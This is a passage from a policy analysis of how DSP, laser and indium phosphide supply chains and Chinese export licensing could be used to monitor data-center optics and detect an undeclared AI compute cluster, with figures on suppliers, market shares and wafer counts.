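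| Supplier | Home | Known PAM4 product | Public evidence of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell | United States | Ara, 1.6T | Company reports mass shipments |
| Broadcom | United States | Sian3, 1.6T; Taurus, 1.6T (samples) | Supplies Innolight and Eoptolink |
| Nvidia | United States | 1.6T, reportedly in development | None found |
| MaxLinear | United States | Rushmore, 1.6T | Company-wide growth only |
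| Credo | United States | Transmit-only chip, 800G | None found |
| Airoha | Taiwan | Speed not established | None found |
| NOEIC | China | Speed not established | Named as a main supplier, no units |

Low production volume matters much less to a government that wants to hide one site than to a commercial buyer that needs millions of modules. A Chinese designer that could not win orders from Google might still make 50,000 working chips for a state project, even if most chips on each wafer failed.

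### Whether to ask the foundry

If TSMC makes the chips for Marvell, Broadcom and most of their competitors, a monitor could ask TSMC for its records of them. Those records would also cover designers too small or too new for the monitor to have noticed, as well as chips that Nvidia designs for itself. A monitor of AI accelerators would need TSMC's records anyway and could ask for the records on both kinds of chip at once.

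The foundry knows much less about each chip, however. It counts wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, and sends them to be cut, packaged and tested. If a DSP measured 100 square millimeters, a figure chosen for illustration, a standard wafer would hold about 640 of them. If 80 percent worked, a hidden cluster with 50,000 modules would need about 100 wafers, while supplying 42 million modules would take about 82,000. An error of one percentage point in the share of working chips would shift the estimated total by about 525,000 chips, ten times what the hidden cluster needs.

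The companies that package and test the chips could give exact counts, but some of them are in China. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes company filings, lists China, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Canada as the main locations of Marvell's outside packaging and testing plants. Marvell's public accounts don't provide these counts. The company had committed to pay foundries and testing partners $1.87 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the filing in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, but that sum covers all its products.

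TSMC is probably also a weaker chokepoint for slower chips, because designers can use older manufacturing processes that more foundries offer. These slower DSPs may matter most in China, because export controls limit Chinese cloud companies to clusters that need only 100G and 400G modules. Foundry records are therefore most useful for checking designers' totals, for example by revealing a product line or company missing from the reports.

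### What the sales records could reveal

US authorities have far better jurisdiction over signal-processing chips than over module assembly. Broadcom and Marvell are both based in California, so they can be made to hand over records whether or not Beijing cooperates. However, those records trace the chips only as far as the module assembler, so they are further from the data center than the assembler's own records.

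The country of delivery is a poor guide to where the chips are used. PolicyRisk reports that about 77 percent of Marvell's fiscal 2026 revenue came from shipments to customers with operations in Asia. Many of those chips went into modules that were shipped back to American data centers, so a jump in deliveries to China could reflect data center construction in the United States.

A monitor could still use the records to estimate how many modules stay in China. Suppose Broadcom and Marvell deliver 10 million DSPs to assemblers there in a year, and customs records abroad show 9 million modules arriving from the same plants. If each module contains one DSP, about 1 million chips remained in China as installed modules, stock or scrap. The monitor could compare that number with the modules in declared Chinese data centers. A difference of several hundred thousand would be hard to explain, but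 ordinary changes in stock could account for a difference of 50,000, which is only 0.5 percent of deliveries.

Separating the chips by speed would sharpen the comparison. An order of 50,000 chips is about 0.1 percent of the fast modules shipped in 2025 but about 0.5 percent of the 10 million 1.6T modules expected in 2026. Non-AI demand is also probably lowest at 1.6T, although looking only at that speed would exclude the slower modules that Chinese clusters use.

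DSPs also go into active electrical cables, which are copper cables with a chip at each end to extend their range. Marvell cites a forecast that DSPs for these cables will reach nearly 40 million units a year by 2028, about the number of fast optical modules shipped in 2025. A monitor requesting the number of DSPs sold would have to specify product types, because the total would include chips for both cables and optical modules.

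### Modules that leave out the DSP

All of these calculations assume that a module contains a DSP, but linear-drive modules do not. *Linear Pluggable Optics* (Ramachandra and Rezaie, 2026) explains that the DSP's work moves to the switch ASIC and to the module's driver and amplifier. The switch chip must have enough equalization to compensate for the circuit board, the optics and the fiber, because nothing in the module re-times the signal. The driver and amplifier must be highly linear (their output must stay proportional to their input), or they would distort the signal's four levels.

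Operators want these modules because they use less power. A comparison by Cisco puts the saving at 30 percent, while IEEE ComSoc puts it at 50 percent or more. However, the modules have a higher error rate, which shortens the distance the link can cover. Patel's guide to module types gives a reach of 500 meters to 2 kilometers for the DR class, in which each lane has its own fiber. Linear modules for single-mode fiber, the type used for all but the shortest optical links, are generally designed for the short end of that range. That is still enough for most links inside one building, so the shorter reach would not stop someone hiding a cluster from using them.

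It is unclear how widely operators use linear drive in 2026. Ramachandra and Rezaie describe adoption as limited, especially at 800G, because operators have already designed their data centers around DSPs. They cite Cignal AI's view, after a 2025 trade show, that linear modules with 100G lanes had probably arrived too late to win more than a small share. However, Eoptolink offers 400G and 800G linear modules at high volume, and some Juniper and Arista switches accept them without hardware changes. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* reports that TrendForce expects more use and that product plans are moving toward linear drive and silicon photonics. None of these sources gives a 2026 shipment figure.

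Linear-receive optics, a compromise favored at faster lane speeds, keep the module's DSP for sending and drop it for receiving. LightCounting saw a growing consensus in 2024 that 200G lanes might need this design, and Ramachandra and Rezaie think it is the better choice at 1.6T, where the first modules with full DSPs drew more than 30 watts. Marvell and Credo both sell transmit-only DSPs for these modules. A monitor counting DSPs would therefore include linear-receive modules, and the modules it misses would mostly be those running at 100G per lane or below.

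That gap is large enough to hide a cluster. An assembler that secretly made 50,000 ordinary modules would have to explain 50,000 missing DSPs, perhaps by claiming they were defective, but if it made linear modules instead, its DSP deliveries would match its reported sales exactly. A buyer could also go back to 100G modules, many of which use two-level signals and need only a simple re-timing chip. Matching the capacity of an 800G network would then take eight times as many modules and switch ports, which would be expensive and leave more records elsewhere.

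A monitor could partly close the gap by tracking other chips. Every module, with or without a DSP, needs an amplifier to receive data. Marvell, MACOM and Semtech are among the companies that make these amplifiers for linear designs. Linear modules also depend on a capable switch chip, and the market for those is narrow as well. Every module also needs a light source, whatever its electronics.

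## Lasers for optical modules

Counting lasers would cover the linear-drive modules that a count of DSPs misses. It would also give a monitor a second set of suppliers to track, most of them in the United States, Japan and Taiwan.

### Why silicon cannot make the light

A semiconductor emits light when an electron drops across the bandgap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have, and releases the energy as a photon. Because a photon carries very little momentum, the electron must end up with nearly the momentum it started with. Indium phosphide has a direct bandgap, meaning that the electron and the vacant state below it have matching momentum. In silicon, which has an indirect bandgap, the two momenta differ, so an electron can emit a photon only if a vibration of the crystal makes up the difference. This happens so rarely that the electron usually loses its energy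 as heat first.

Silicon is still good at guiding light. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometers, so the 1,310-nanometer light common inside data centers has about 0.95 electronvolts per photon. That is less than silicon's bandgap of about 1.1 electronvolts, so the photons pass through without lifting an electron across it. Indium phosphide has a bandgap of 1.34 electronvolts, which corresponds to about 925 nanometers, so laser makers grow thin layers of related alloys on it that emit at 1,310. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, every silicon photonics platform in production, including Nvidia's and Broadcom's, still needs an indium phosphide laser.

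### Two ways to put data on the light

Switching a laser rapidly between brightness levels makes its wavelength drift, an effect called chirp. Different wavelengths travel through fiber at slightly different speeds, so a chirped signal blurs. An EML reduces this problem by leaving the laser on. *EMLs* (Shivaprasad, 2026), an article by a product manager at Lumentum, describes an EML as two devices on one indium phosphide chip. A distributed feedback laser, whose built-in grating holds it to one wavelength, produces steady light. An electro-absorption modulator next to it absorbs more or less of that light as the voltage across the modulator changes, so the four PAM4 voltage levels become four levels of brightness.

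A CW laser is a similar laser without the modulator. Its light enters a silicon chip, which splits it among several lanes, each with its own modulator. A common type of modulator sends the light down two paths and uses a voltage to delay the light in one of them. Where the paths rejoin, the two beams reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay.

An EML maker has to build a high-speed modulator into the laser chip, while a silicon foundry makes the modulator used with a CW laser. DQIndia's *AI data centers ignite laser shortage wave*, citing TrendForce research, reports that few companies can make EMLs and that the simpler CW design has more suppliers.

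### How many lasers a module needs

Each lane in an EML module has its own laser. According to Shivaprasad, an 800G module uses eight 100G EMLs or four 200G EMLs. A 1.6T module with 200G lanes needs eight 200G EMLs.

The number of CW lasers depends on how many lanes share each one. If four lanes share a laser, each lane gets less than a quarter of its light, so the designer can use fewer lasers only if they are more powerful. The table gives the numbers for two and four lanes per laser.

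| Module | Lanes | EMLs | CW lasers, four lanes each | CW lasers, two lanes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800G | 8 × 100G | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 800G | 4 × 200G | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.6T | 8 × 200G | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The CW figures apply to modules in which each lane has its own fiber. Some longer-reach modules send four lanes down one fiber at four different wavelengths. These modules need at least four CW lasers, because each laser emits only one wavelength.

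If a monitor knew only that an assembler had received 8 million CW lasers, it could not tell whether the assembler had built 2 million or 4 million eight-lane 800G modules. EML counts are less ambiguous, but 8 million 200G EMLs could still mean either 1 million 1.6T modules or 2 million 800G modules. The monitor would need a parts list for each module model, such as the FCC has proposed.

Even with such a list, an assembler could report lasers used for an undeclared cluster as faulty parts. Suppose it reports making 1 million 800G modules with eight EMLs each, and its suppliers report sending it 1 million DSPs and 8.4 million EMLs. The DSP count matches the reported modules. The extra 400,000 lasers would be enough for 50,000 unreported linear-drive modules, but the assembler could also have lost just under 5 percent of its lasers in assembly and testing. An auditor would have to check its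 scrap records to find out which happened.

### Who makes them

TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026), published in June, has the most detailed public figures. It forecasts that suppliers will double their combined capacity for EMLs and CW lasers in 2026, to about 50.7 million a month. Its three concentration figures cover different things.

| Laser type | Companies | Combined share | Share of what |
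|---|---|---|---|
| EML | Lumentum, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric | About 72% | Market |
| CW | Broadcom, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent, LandMark/LuxNet | About 74% | Production capacity |
| Both together | Broadcom, Lumentum, Sumitomo Electric | 55% | Market, 2026 forecast |

The EML and CW figures are not directly comparable. The EML figure is the combined share of the top three suppliers, while the CW figure adds up four entries, one of which combines two Taiwanese companies, LandMark and LuxNet. The smallest of four entries can hold at most a quarter of their total, so the three largest CW suppliers have between about 56 and 74 percent of capacity. Capacity also differs from sales, since a factory may run below its limit or fail to sell what it makes.

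The combined share is lower because different companies lead in each type. Lumentum leads in EMLs but is not among the CW leaders that TrendForce names, while Sumitomo Electric is among the CW leaders but not the EML leaders. Only Broadcom is near the top in both. For a buyer who insists on EMLs, only about 28 percent of supply comes from outside the top three, compared with 45 percent for a buyer who will take either type. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (August 2026) also describes EMLs as controlled by a few large companies and the CW market as shared among several tiers of suppliers.

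Changing laser type means ordering a different module, because the two types are not interchangeable within an existing design. The owner of a hidden cluster could skip much of the testing that a large cloud company would require and buy whichever type it could get with the least scrutiny. A monitor would therefore need records from all seven companies in the table, and would still miss about a quarter of each market.

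Tom's Hardware reports that Lumentum and Coherent together make most of the world's high-speed lasers for data centers. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figures, which don't include Coherent in the top three suppliers. If TrendForce listed those three in order of market share, Lumentum and Coherent could have at most about 37 percent between them. Monitoring only these two American companies would miss Broadcom and the Japanese suppliers.

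### Whether Lumentum is alone at 200G

Investors sometimes describe a much narrower chokepoint. Borecraft's blog post *InP is the real chokepoint behind every 1.6T optical module* calls Lumentum the only company shipping 200G EMLs in volume. If that were true, a monitor could track the lasers in the fastest EML modules through one American company.

Lumentum itself claims less, as Shivaprasad writes only that the company ships 200G EMLs "at scale", not that nobody else does. Tom's Hardware reports that Coherent has EMLs in production on its newest line but doesn't give their speed. TrendForce doesn't break down its 72 percent by speed either, so the figure doesn't show whether Broadcom or Mitsubishi Electric sells the 200G type in volume.

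The size of the market also makes the claim doubtful, unless most 1.6T modules use silicon photonics instead of EMLs. If the 10 million or more 1.6T modules expected in 2026 all used EMLs, they would need more than 80 million of the 200G type, whereas Lumentum reported shipping about 125 million optical components of all kinds over five years. The evidence supports calling Lumentum the leading supplier, as TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) does, but not the only one.

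Even if one company made all 200G EMLs, monitoring it would not expose a hidden cluster, because the cluster's owner could build an 800G network from modules with eight 100G EMLs or use silicon photonics.

### The shortage

Laser makers have not kept up with demand. In May 2026 Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told analysts that the company's EML output fell more than 30 percent short of demand, compared with a shortfall of 25 to 30 percent a quarter earlier. Vallo's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* attributes the shortage to a lack of qualified production rather than raw wafers. A factory has to grow the crystal layers, process the chips, run them for long periods to weed out early failures, and show that the rest will last.

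Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ. In April 2026 LightCounting expected it to be over by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware. Coherent's progress supported that view, as the company expected to double its internal capacity by the end of June, a quarter ahead of plan, by moving from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers, which yield more than four times as many devices. But in October Hurlston told Bloomberg that Lumentum was sold out through early 2029 and would remain 30 percent short on some products through 2028, as Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight* reports.

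Both could be partly right, because LightCounting's forecast covers all transceivers while Hurlston spoke only about his own company. Customers may also reserve years of output without being short of parts today. Tom's Hardware points out that Lumentum's valuation depends on the shortage persisting, so Hurlston has a reason to stress it. Still, his figures are newer, and the shortage seems likely to outlast 2026, at least at Lumentum.

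A laser shortage helps a monitor because it can force suppliers to ration their output, as TechInsights reports Lumentum had to do among key accounts in 2025. A supplier that rations must know its customers and their plans fairly well, so an unknown company asking for 400,000 lasers would attract attention. An established assembler could avoid that attention by diverting part of its own allocation, and 400,000 lasers is less than 1 percent of one month's industry capacity.

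The shortage may also push buyers toward companies that a monitor does not follow. DQIndia reports that module makers and cloud companies are looking for second suppliers and alternative designs because Nvidia reserved so much EML capacity. The market becomes less concentrated as smaller suppliers win these orders.

### Nvidia's contracts with Lumentum and Coherent

On March 2, 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Lumentum and Coherent. It invested $2 billion in Lumentum and made a multibillion-dollar purchase commitment that came with rights to future capacity for advanced laser components (NVIDIA, 2026). It also invested $2 billion in Coherent on similar terms, with a commitment covering laser and optical networking products (NVIDIA, 2026, separate announcement). Neither agreement is exclusive, and both investments will help pay for new manufacturing capacity in the United States.

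Contracts like these make some sales easier to trace. A supplier that reserves capacity for one customer needs forecasts of product types, quantities and dates, which an auditor could compare with later deliveries. Nvidia is an American company, and any monitoring of accelerators would have to include it. If it buys a large share of the lasers, a monitor can account for that share through one buyer and concentrate on the rest.

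But Nvidia sells most of the modules and switches containing these lasers to cloud companies, server makers and distributors, so the contracts don't show which buildings the equipment ends up in. A laser maker may also ship the chips to one of Nvidia's contract manufacturers, whose address is neither Nvidia's nor its customer's.

Under some of these contracts, payments are a poor guide to how many lasers were delivered. StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of Lumentum's August 2026 earnings call, reports that the company sells pump lasers (which power the amplifiers in long-distance fiber links) mostly under three-year "take-or-pay" contracts. Under such a contract, the customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it takes less. If the Nvidia agreements have similar terms, bank records would show how much Nvidia owed, but only shipping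 records would show how many lasers it received.

Quality control may leave more useful records. *The Backbone of AI Infrastructure* (Venkat, 2026), written by the head of Lumentum's components business, lists traceability among what customers increasingly want from optical parts, presumably meaning the ability to trace a faulty laser to its production batch. An inspector who had already found suspicious modules could use such records to learn which assembler received their lasers, but the records would not reveal a site that nobody suspected.

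### Chinese laser makers

Whether a Chinese cluster could avoid these suppliers depends on the type and speed of laser it needs. Public evidence on Chinese laser makers is thin, and much of it comes from their competitors. In the August call, Lumentum's managers said they had seen no real effect yet from Chinese indium phosphide factories, and claimed clear advantages in technology and in the share of working chips for EMLs and for medium- and high-power lasers. Vallo writes that Chinese module makers still need access to advanced foreign lasers.

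TrendForce names no mainland Chinese company among the leaders, so Chinese companies have at most 28 percent of the EML market and 26 percent of CW capacity. Their EML share is probably much lower, since Coherent and Sumitomo Electric also sell EMLs.

China's position is probably weakest in 200G EMLs, which are the hardest to make, and strongest in CW lasers, whose simpler design has already allowed more companies to enter the market. Its position in 100G EMLs is probably in between, and these may matter most because Chinese cloud companies' clusters need only 100G and 400G modules. Shivaprasad describes a 400G module that uses four 100G EMLs, so a secret project using such modules would not need the 200G lasers in which Lumentum claims to lead.

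A hidden site also needs very few lasers. If Chinese companies had only 1 percent of the world's combined capacity for EMLs and CW lasers, they could make about 500,000 a month. At two to four CW lasers per module, 50,000 modules would need 100,000 to 200,000 CW lasers.

A state might accept low-quality lasers despite their drawbacks. Vallo warns that an available laser is not necessarily one that a large cloud company has approved. Shivaprasad explains that if one laser fails during a training run on 50,000 GPUs, the whole computation may have to go back to its last checkpoint. A state could reduce such losses by testing the lasers longer, saving progress more often and keeping spare links. American and Japanese records would therefore reveal little about a Chinese cluster built with Chinese lasers.

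### Co-packaged optics

A co-packaged switch still needs lasers, but its short electrical path lets designers leave out the pluggable module and its DSP. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) estimate in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* that an 800G module draws 16 to 17 watts, while one of Nvidia's co-packaged switches uses 4 to 5 watts per 800G of bandwidth, including the lasers.

The optical parts beside the switch chip are made of silicon, so the light has to come from elsewhere. Designers usually put the lasers in a separate unit that plugs into the front of the switch, away from the hottest components, where a technician can replace it. In September 2026 Lumentum announced such a unit, which supplies eight wavelengths at about 250 milliwatts each and should be available in the first half of 2027. These CW lasers are more powerful than those in ordinary modules, and Tom's Hardware describes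 them as harder to make than the EMLs they replace.

In co-packaged switches, each laser serves more lanes, so a switch needs fewer lasers. Nvidia claims that its co-packaged switches use a quarter as many lasers as equivalent pluggable modules would. One of these switches has 144 ports of 800G. With EML modules, it would need 576 lasers, one for each 200G lane, so Nvidia's claim implies 144 lasers, or one per port. This assumes that Nvidia was comparing its switch with EML modules. Silicon photonics modules already share lasers between lanes, so a comparison with them would imply fewer than 144.

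A monitor who ignored this change would underestimate the size of new networks, because the same number of lasers could serve four times as many ports. Patel and colleagues expect co-packaged optics to spread mainly in the links that join accelerators into one tightly connected group, which now run over copper. Lasers for those links would add to demand, so total laser sales could still rise. A count of lasers alone could not distinguish these lasers from those for the back-end network.

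The sales records would also involve different companies. Lasers for pluggable modules mostly go to assemblers, the largest of which are Chinese, while lasers for co-packaged switches go to switch builders or their contractors. Broadcom makes lasers, switch chips and co-packaged switches, so it could supply some of its own lasers without a sale that a monitor could see.

This change will be gradual. Converge Digest's *Lumentum revenue soars 90 as AI data center optics drive record quarter* reports that Lumentum expected meaningful revenue from its high-power lasers in the last quarter of 2026. In August, however, Lumentum expected high-volume shipments only from the second half of 2027. Patel and colleagues expect limited adoption in back-end networks at first, because cloud companies worry about repairs and don't want to depend on one vendor. A cluster built in 2026 would almost certainly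 use pluggable modules, so EMLs and ordinary CW lasers are the ones to count for now.

### Lasers against the five tests

The laser market is less concentrated than the market for high-speed DSPs, which come mainly from two American companies. If a monitor needed to cover only EMLs, the combined share of the top three suppliers would look strong. But module makers can use CW lasers instead, which makes monitoring those three suppliers considerably less effective.

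Jurisdiction is more favorable for lasers than for modules, though monitoring them would involve more governments than monitoring DSPs. Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent are American, Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric are Japanese, and the other two leaders are Taiwanese. Lumentum makes its wafers in the United States, Britain and Japan and assembles products in Thailand, so inspectors could check production figures without China's consent. But the laser makers depend on wafers and indium that come partly from China under export licenses.

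Every optical link needs a laser, so lasers are harder to avoid than DSPs. An evader's main option is to choose a different type of laser, such as VCSELs (vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers), which TrendForce's figures leave out. VCSELs are made from gallium arsenide instead of indium phosphide and usually serve links of 100 meters or less. Much of a network inside one building could run on them. A monitor could count VCSELs too, but they are also used in phones, so the count would include a large market unrelated to data centers.

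Laser makers are at least as far from the final site as DSP makers. DQIndia reports that many CW laser suppliers send their chips to outside companies for cutting and testing, which adds a step before the assembler. Those companies could provide independent counts, but they would also need to be monitored. Some lasers are never sold separately, because Coherent and Lumentum also make modules and can use their own chips.

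The planned merger of Lumentum and Marvell would remove a useful check on delivery records. When different companies make the DSPs and lasers, an auditor can compare two independent records of deliveries to the same assembler. A merged company could report both, and a mistake or false entry might affect both counts. The merger is due to close in the first half of 2028, according to CBS News' *Marvell Technology to buy Lumentum in $115 billion AI connectivity deal*, so the records should stay separate until then.

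Demand from outside AI is hard to measure. Hurlston said that telecom customers used to buy lasers by the hundreds, while Nvidia and the largest cloud companies now want hundreds of millions. This suggests that telecom accounts for few of the units, but the cloud companies also use fast modules in ordinary data centers, and none of the TrendForce figures separates AI use from ordinary use. Monitoring only 200G EMLs would probably exclude most non-AI demand, but also the slower lasers that a Chinese cluster is most likely to use.

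## Indium phosphide under Chinese export licensing

EMLs and CW lasers are made from indium phosphide wafers, and since February 2025 companies have needed a license to export those wafers from China. Applicants must disclose their customers and what the customers will do with the wafers. A monitor of optical parts would ask for much the same information, so the Chinese policy is a test of how well monitoring would work upstream of the laser.

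### The wafer and its makers

Laser makers buy indium phosphide as substrates, which are thin polished discs sawn from a single crystal. Suppliers make the crystal by combining indium with phosphorus, melting the compound under pressure and letting it solidify slowly so that the atoms line up. Laser makers then grow the light-emitting layers on the substrate. These layers take on the atomic spacing of the crystal beneath them, and on a poorly matched crystal such as silicon they develop defects that can ruin the laser.

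Refiners extract indium mainly as a by-product of zinc. *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026), a Reuters report, cites US Geological Survey figures showing that China produced 70 percent of the world's indium in 2024. Most indium goes into transparent coatings for flat screens, and a 6-inch indium phosphide wafer contains less than 50 grams of it. A monitor would therefore learn almost nothing about lasers from sales of the metal.

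Far fewer companies make indium phosphide substrates. Chen and Mo report that Sumitomo Electric and AXT together account for almost 80 percent of production, and JX Advanced Metals for around 10 percent. The top three therefore have about 90 percent, while TrendForce puts the comparable share for EMLs at 72 percent.

AXT is based in California but makes most of its indium phosphide wafers in China, through its subsidiary Beijing Tongmei Xtal Technology, and needs Chinese licenses to export them. Sumitomo makes its own lasers, and a person familiar with the industry told Reuters that the company uses much of its substrate output itself. Other laser makers may therefore depend on AXT more than the market shares suggest.

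Several Chinese companies are also expanding. In April 2026, Yunnan Germanium announced an investment to raise its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year, and Guangdong Xiandao is building a plant for 40 tons of crystal a year.

### Permits and shipments since February 2025

China's commerce ministry and customs agency announced the controls on February 4, 2025, and they took effect the same day, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025). The International Energy Agency's summary, *Decision to implement export controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium* (2025), lists three indium materials: indium phosphide, trimethylindium and triethylindium. The last two supply the indium when a manufacturer grows a laser's layers. The list does not include indium metal, so a Japanese substrate maker could still buy its raw material in China without this license.

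AXT announced the first permits in a June 11 filing with US securities regulators, *Form 8-K* (2025). The permits allowed Tongmei "to resume shipping" to certain customers, which implies that those exports had stopped for about four months. The ministry approved more customers in August. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Tongmei receives China export permits to resume shipping InP substrates* (2025) reports that AXT expected several million dollars of extra revenue that quarter as a result.

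The table follows AXT's revenue since then. It includes sales inside China, so it is only a rough guide to exports.

| Quarter | AXT's total revenue | Indium phosphide revenue | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | $18.0 million | $3.6 million | First permits in June |
| Third, 2025 | $28.0 million | $13.1 million | More customers approved in August |
| Fourth, 2025 | $23.0 million | — | Fewer than AXT expected |
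| First, 2026 | $26.9 million | $13.6 million | Some received |
| Second, 2026 | $47.6 million | $30.7 million | New batch of approvals from late May |
| Third, 2026 | $73.4 million | $54.3 million | Sales inside China, which need none, rose strongly |

Comparing AXT's revenue with its forecasts gives better evidence of the effect of licensing than revenue alone, because the company knew how many orders it had when it made the forecasts. It forecast revenue of $19 to $21 million for the third quarter of 2025, then received the August permits and brought in $28 million. For the fourth quarter it forecast $27 to $30 million and brought in $23 million. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to the number of permits. AXT had a reason to blame the regulator for the shortfall, but that would not explain why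 it beat its third-quarter forecast.

By May 2026 the delays had become a diplomatic issue. AXT called export permits "the most significant challenge we currently face". Coherent, a major AXT customer, had just warned of a shortage. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, then joined the business delegation on President Trump's trip to China, partly to raise the delays, three people told Reuters. American and Chinese trade negotiators had discussed the delays in Seoul before the trip.

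The ministry began approving a new batch of exports in late May. Han (2026) reports in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* that suppliers thought the approvals brought only limited relief. By June, the average price of a 6-inch wafer had risen 250 percent since the controls began, to $5,000.

AXT's indium phosphide revenue has since reached 15 times its level in the second quarter of 2025, but licensing still affects the company's planning. Its forecast of about $90 million for the fourth quarter of 2026 counts only products that already have permits or don't need them (Mukherjee, 2026, *Should You Buy, Sell or Hold AXTI Stock*).

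### What an applicant must disclose

The controls fall under the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Applicants submit the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents certifying the end user and end use. The ministry can also demand end-user documents from the government of the buyer's country. The buyer must promise not to change the use or pass the goods to anyone else without the ministry's permission.

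After the sale, the exporter must report when the goods ship and arrive, and how the buyer installs and uses them. It must also keep contracts, invoices and correspondence for at least five years. The ministry can check on end users and put those who don't cooperate on a watchlist, which rules out the simpler types of license for sales to them. These rules come close to requiring a chain of custody, though the regulation alone doesn't show how thoroughly the ministry enforces them.

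The amount of detail depends on the type of license. A single-item license covers one shipment to one end user and lasts at most a year. A general license covers repeated shipments for up to three years, but only exporters with a compliance system and fairly stable customers can apply. AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, said in 2025 that the company had to file for every customer order, according to Semiconductor Today. If so, the ministry has a record of each order Tongmei has applied to ship abroad, including the buyer and the stated purpose.

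The main weakness for a monitor is that the "end user" is most naturally the laser maker. The regulation doesn't define the term, but the laser maker uses up the wafer in its own factory. A report of "installation" would then describe the wafer's arrival at a laser plant, several sales before any data center. The regulation does let the ministry require any other materials it wants, perhaps including a list of the laser maker's customers.

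The ministry may have little reason to do so. Young described the rules as aimed at materials for military applications, and the Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, a Canadian government guide, tells exporters to watch for customers with links to military programs. An applicant could address those concerns by saying that the wafers are for data center lasers, which would be true whether or not the data centers were declared.

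### How quickly a license slows shipments

Because the controls took effect on the day they were announced, foreign buyers had no chance to stockpile wafers beforehand. The ministry normally has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on an application. That period excludes time spent consulting experts or inspecting a company, and no limit applies to cases that need the State Council's approval. Tongmei's four-month wait shows that licensing at a supply-chain stage with few suppliers can halt a major supplier's exports almost at once.

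The effect on the whole market is harder to judge. In November 2026 AXT said that it was rationing wafers among all its customers. These include customers in China, who don't need export permits, so the shortage and at least part of the price rise must come from demand. Sumitomo told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production.

Laser makers have also begun to reduce their dependence on AXT's exports. LandMark, which had suffered from AXT's permit delays, signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026, and Coherent is expanding its own wafer production in Texas. Analysts told Reuters that a new plant usually takes two to three years, so buyers have few alternatives until new plants open.

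Even so, foreign buyers are still arranging multi-year supply from Chinese companies. In November, Yunnan Germanium (full name Lincang Xinyuan Germanium) agreed to supply Applied Optoelectronics for five years. Days later, another Chinese company, Optics Technology, announced a letter of intent to supply Coherent's plants in Switzerland and Sweden. That deal is worth at least $601 million over three years, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal*.

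This dependence would help a monitor enforce disclosure, since a buyer that refused to answer questions would get no wafers. But China can also use it for unrelated purposes. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by Reuters, describes a strategy of slowing exports of materials or attaching conditions to them, instead of blocking finished products. China might use this strategy to retaliate if the United States bans Chinese transceivers.

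A monitor can collect records without the power to delay shipments. The Chinese regulation has a third procedure, now limited to cases such as repairs and trade-show exhibits, in which the exporter registers each shipment beforehand and receives a certificate without a full review. Extending this procedure to ordinary sales would produce a record of every shipment without a nine-week wait.

### Who receives the information

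The applications go to the Chinese commerce ministry, and foreign governments have no right to see them. The regulation requires Chinese citizens and companies to report any foreign request for a visit or inspection related to export controls, and forbids them to accept one without the ministry's consent. Fines run up to 3 million yuan, about $440,000, and in the worst cases the ministry can order a company to suspend operations. Tongmei is a Chinese company, so it would need the ministry's consent to let American inspectors count wafers at its plants, even though its parent is in California.

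Other governments could reconstruct part of the record. Coherent and Lumentum can report the indium phosphide wafers they receive, and customs agencies can check those reports against import data. If most foreign buyers cooperated, a monitor could estimate China's wafer exports without seeing any license applications.

Sales within China are a much larger gap because they need no license. They grew quickly in 2026, and Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* reports that China accounted for more than half of AXT's total revenue in the second quarter. As with modules, a sale between two firms in China leaves no record abroad, and lasers for a secret Chinese cluster would probably come from wafers sold this way.

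The regulation allows the ministry to cooperate with other countries under treaties or on a reciprocal basis, so an agreement on AI could provide for sharing the records. Foreign laser makers might still object because the applications include copies of contracts. A government whose companies compete with Coherent could learn from these how much Coherent buys and at what price.

The regulation also lets the ministry apply the rules to foreign products that contain specific Chinese materials, which could include lasers that Coherent makes on Tongmei wafers. The IEA's summary of the indium controls mentions no such extension. If the ministry imposed one, it could trace the lasers at least one sale closer to the data center, but only Beijing would have the records.

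### How many wafers a hidden cluster needs

A hidden cluster with 50,000 modules would contain 400,000 lasers, at eight EMLs per module. The table assumes that each laser chip takes up 0.25 square millimeters, a size chosen for illustration, and ignores losses at the edge of the wafer. It compares a factory where half the chips work with one where a tenth do.

| Wafer | Chips per wafer | Wafers needed if half work | Wafers needed if a tenth work |
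|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch | About 18,200 | 44 | 220 |
| 6-inch | About 70,700 | 12 | 57 |

Even a very inefficient factory could make the whole cluster's lasers from 220 small wafers, about 0.05 percent of Yunnan Germanium's planned annual capacity. At $5,000 each, 57 large wafers would cost $285,000, or half a percent of AXT's indium phosphide revenue in one quarter. Two standard 25-wafer cassettes could hold all the wafers an efficient factory would need.

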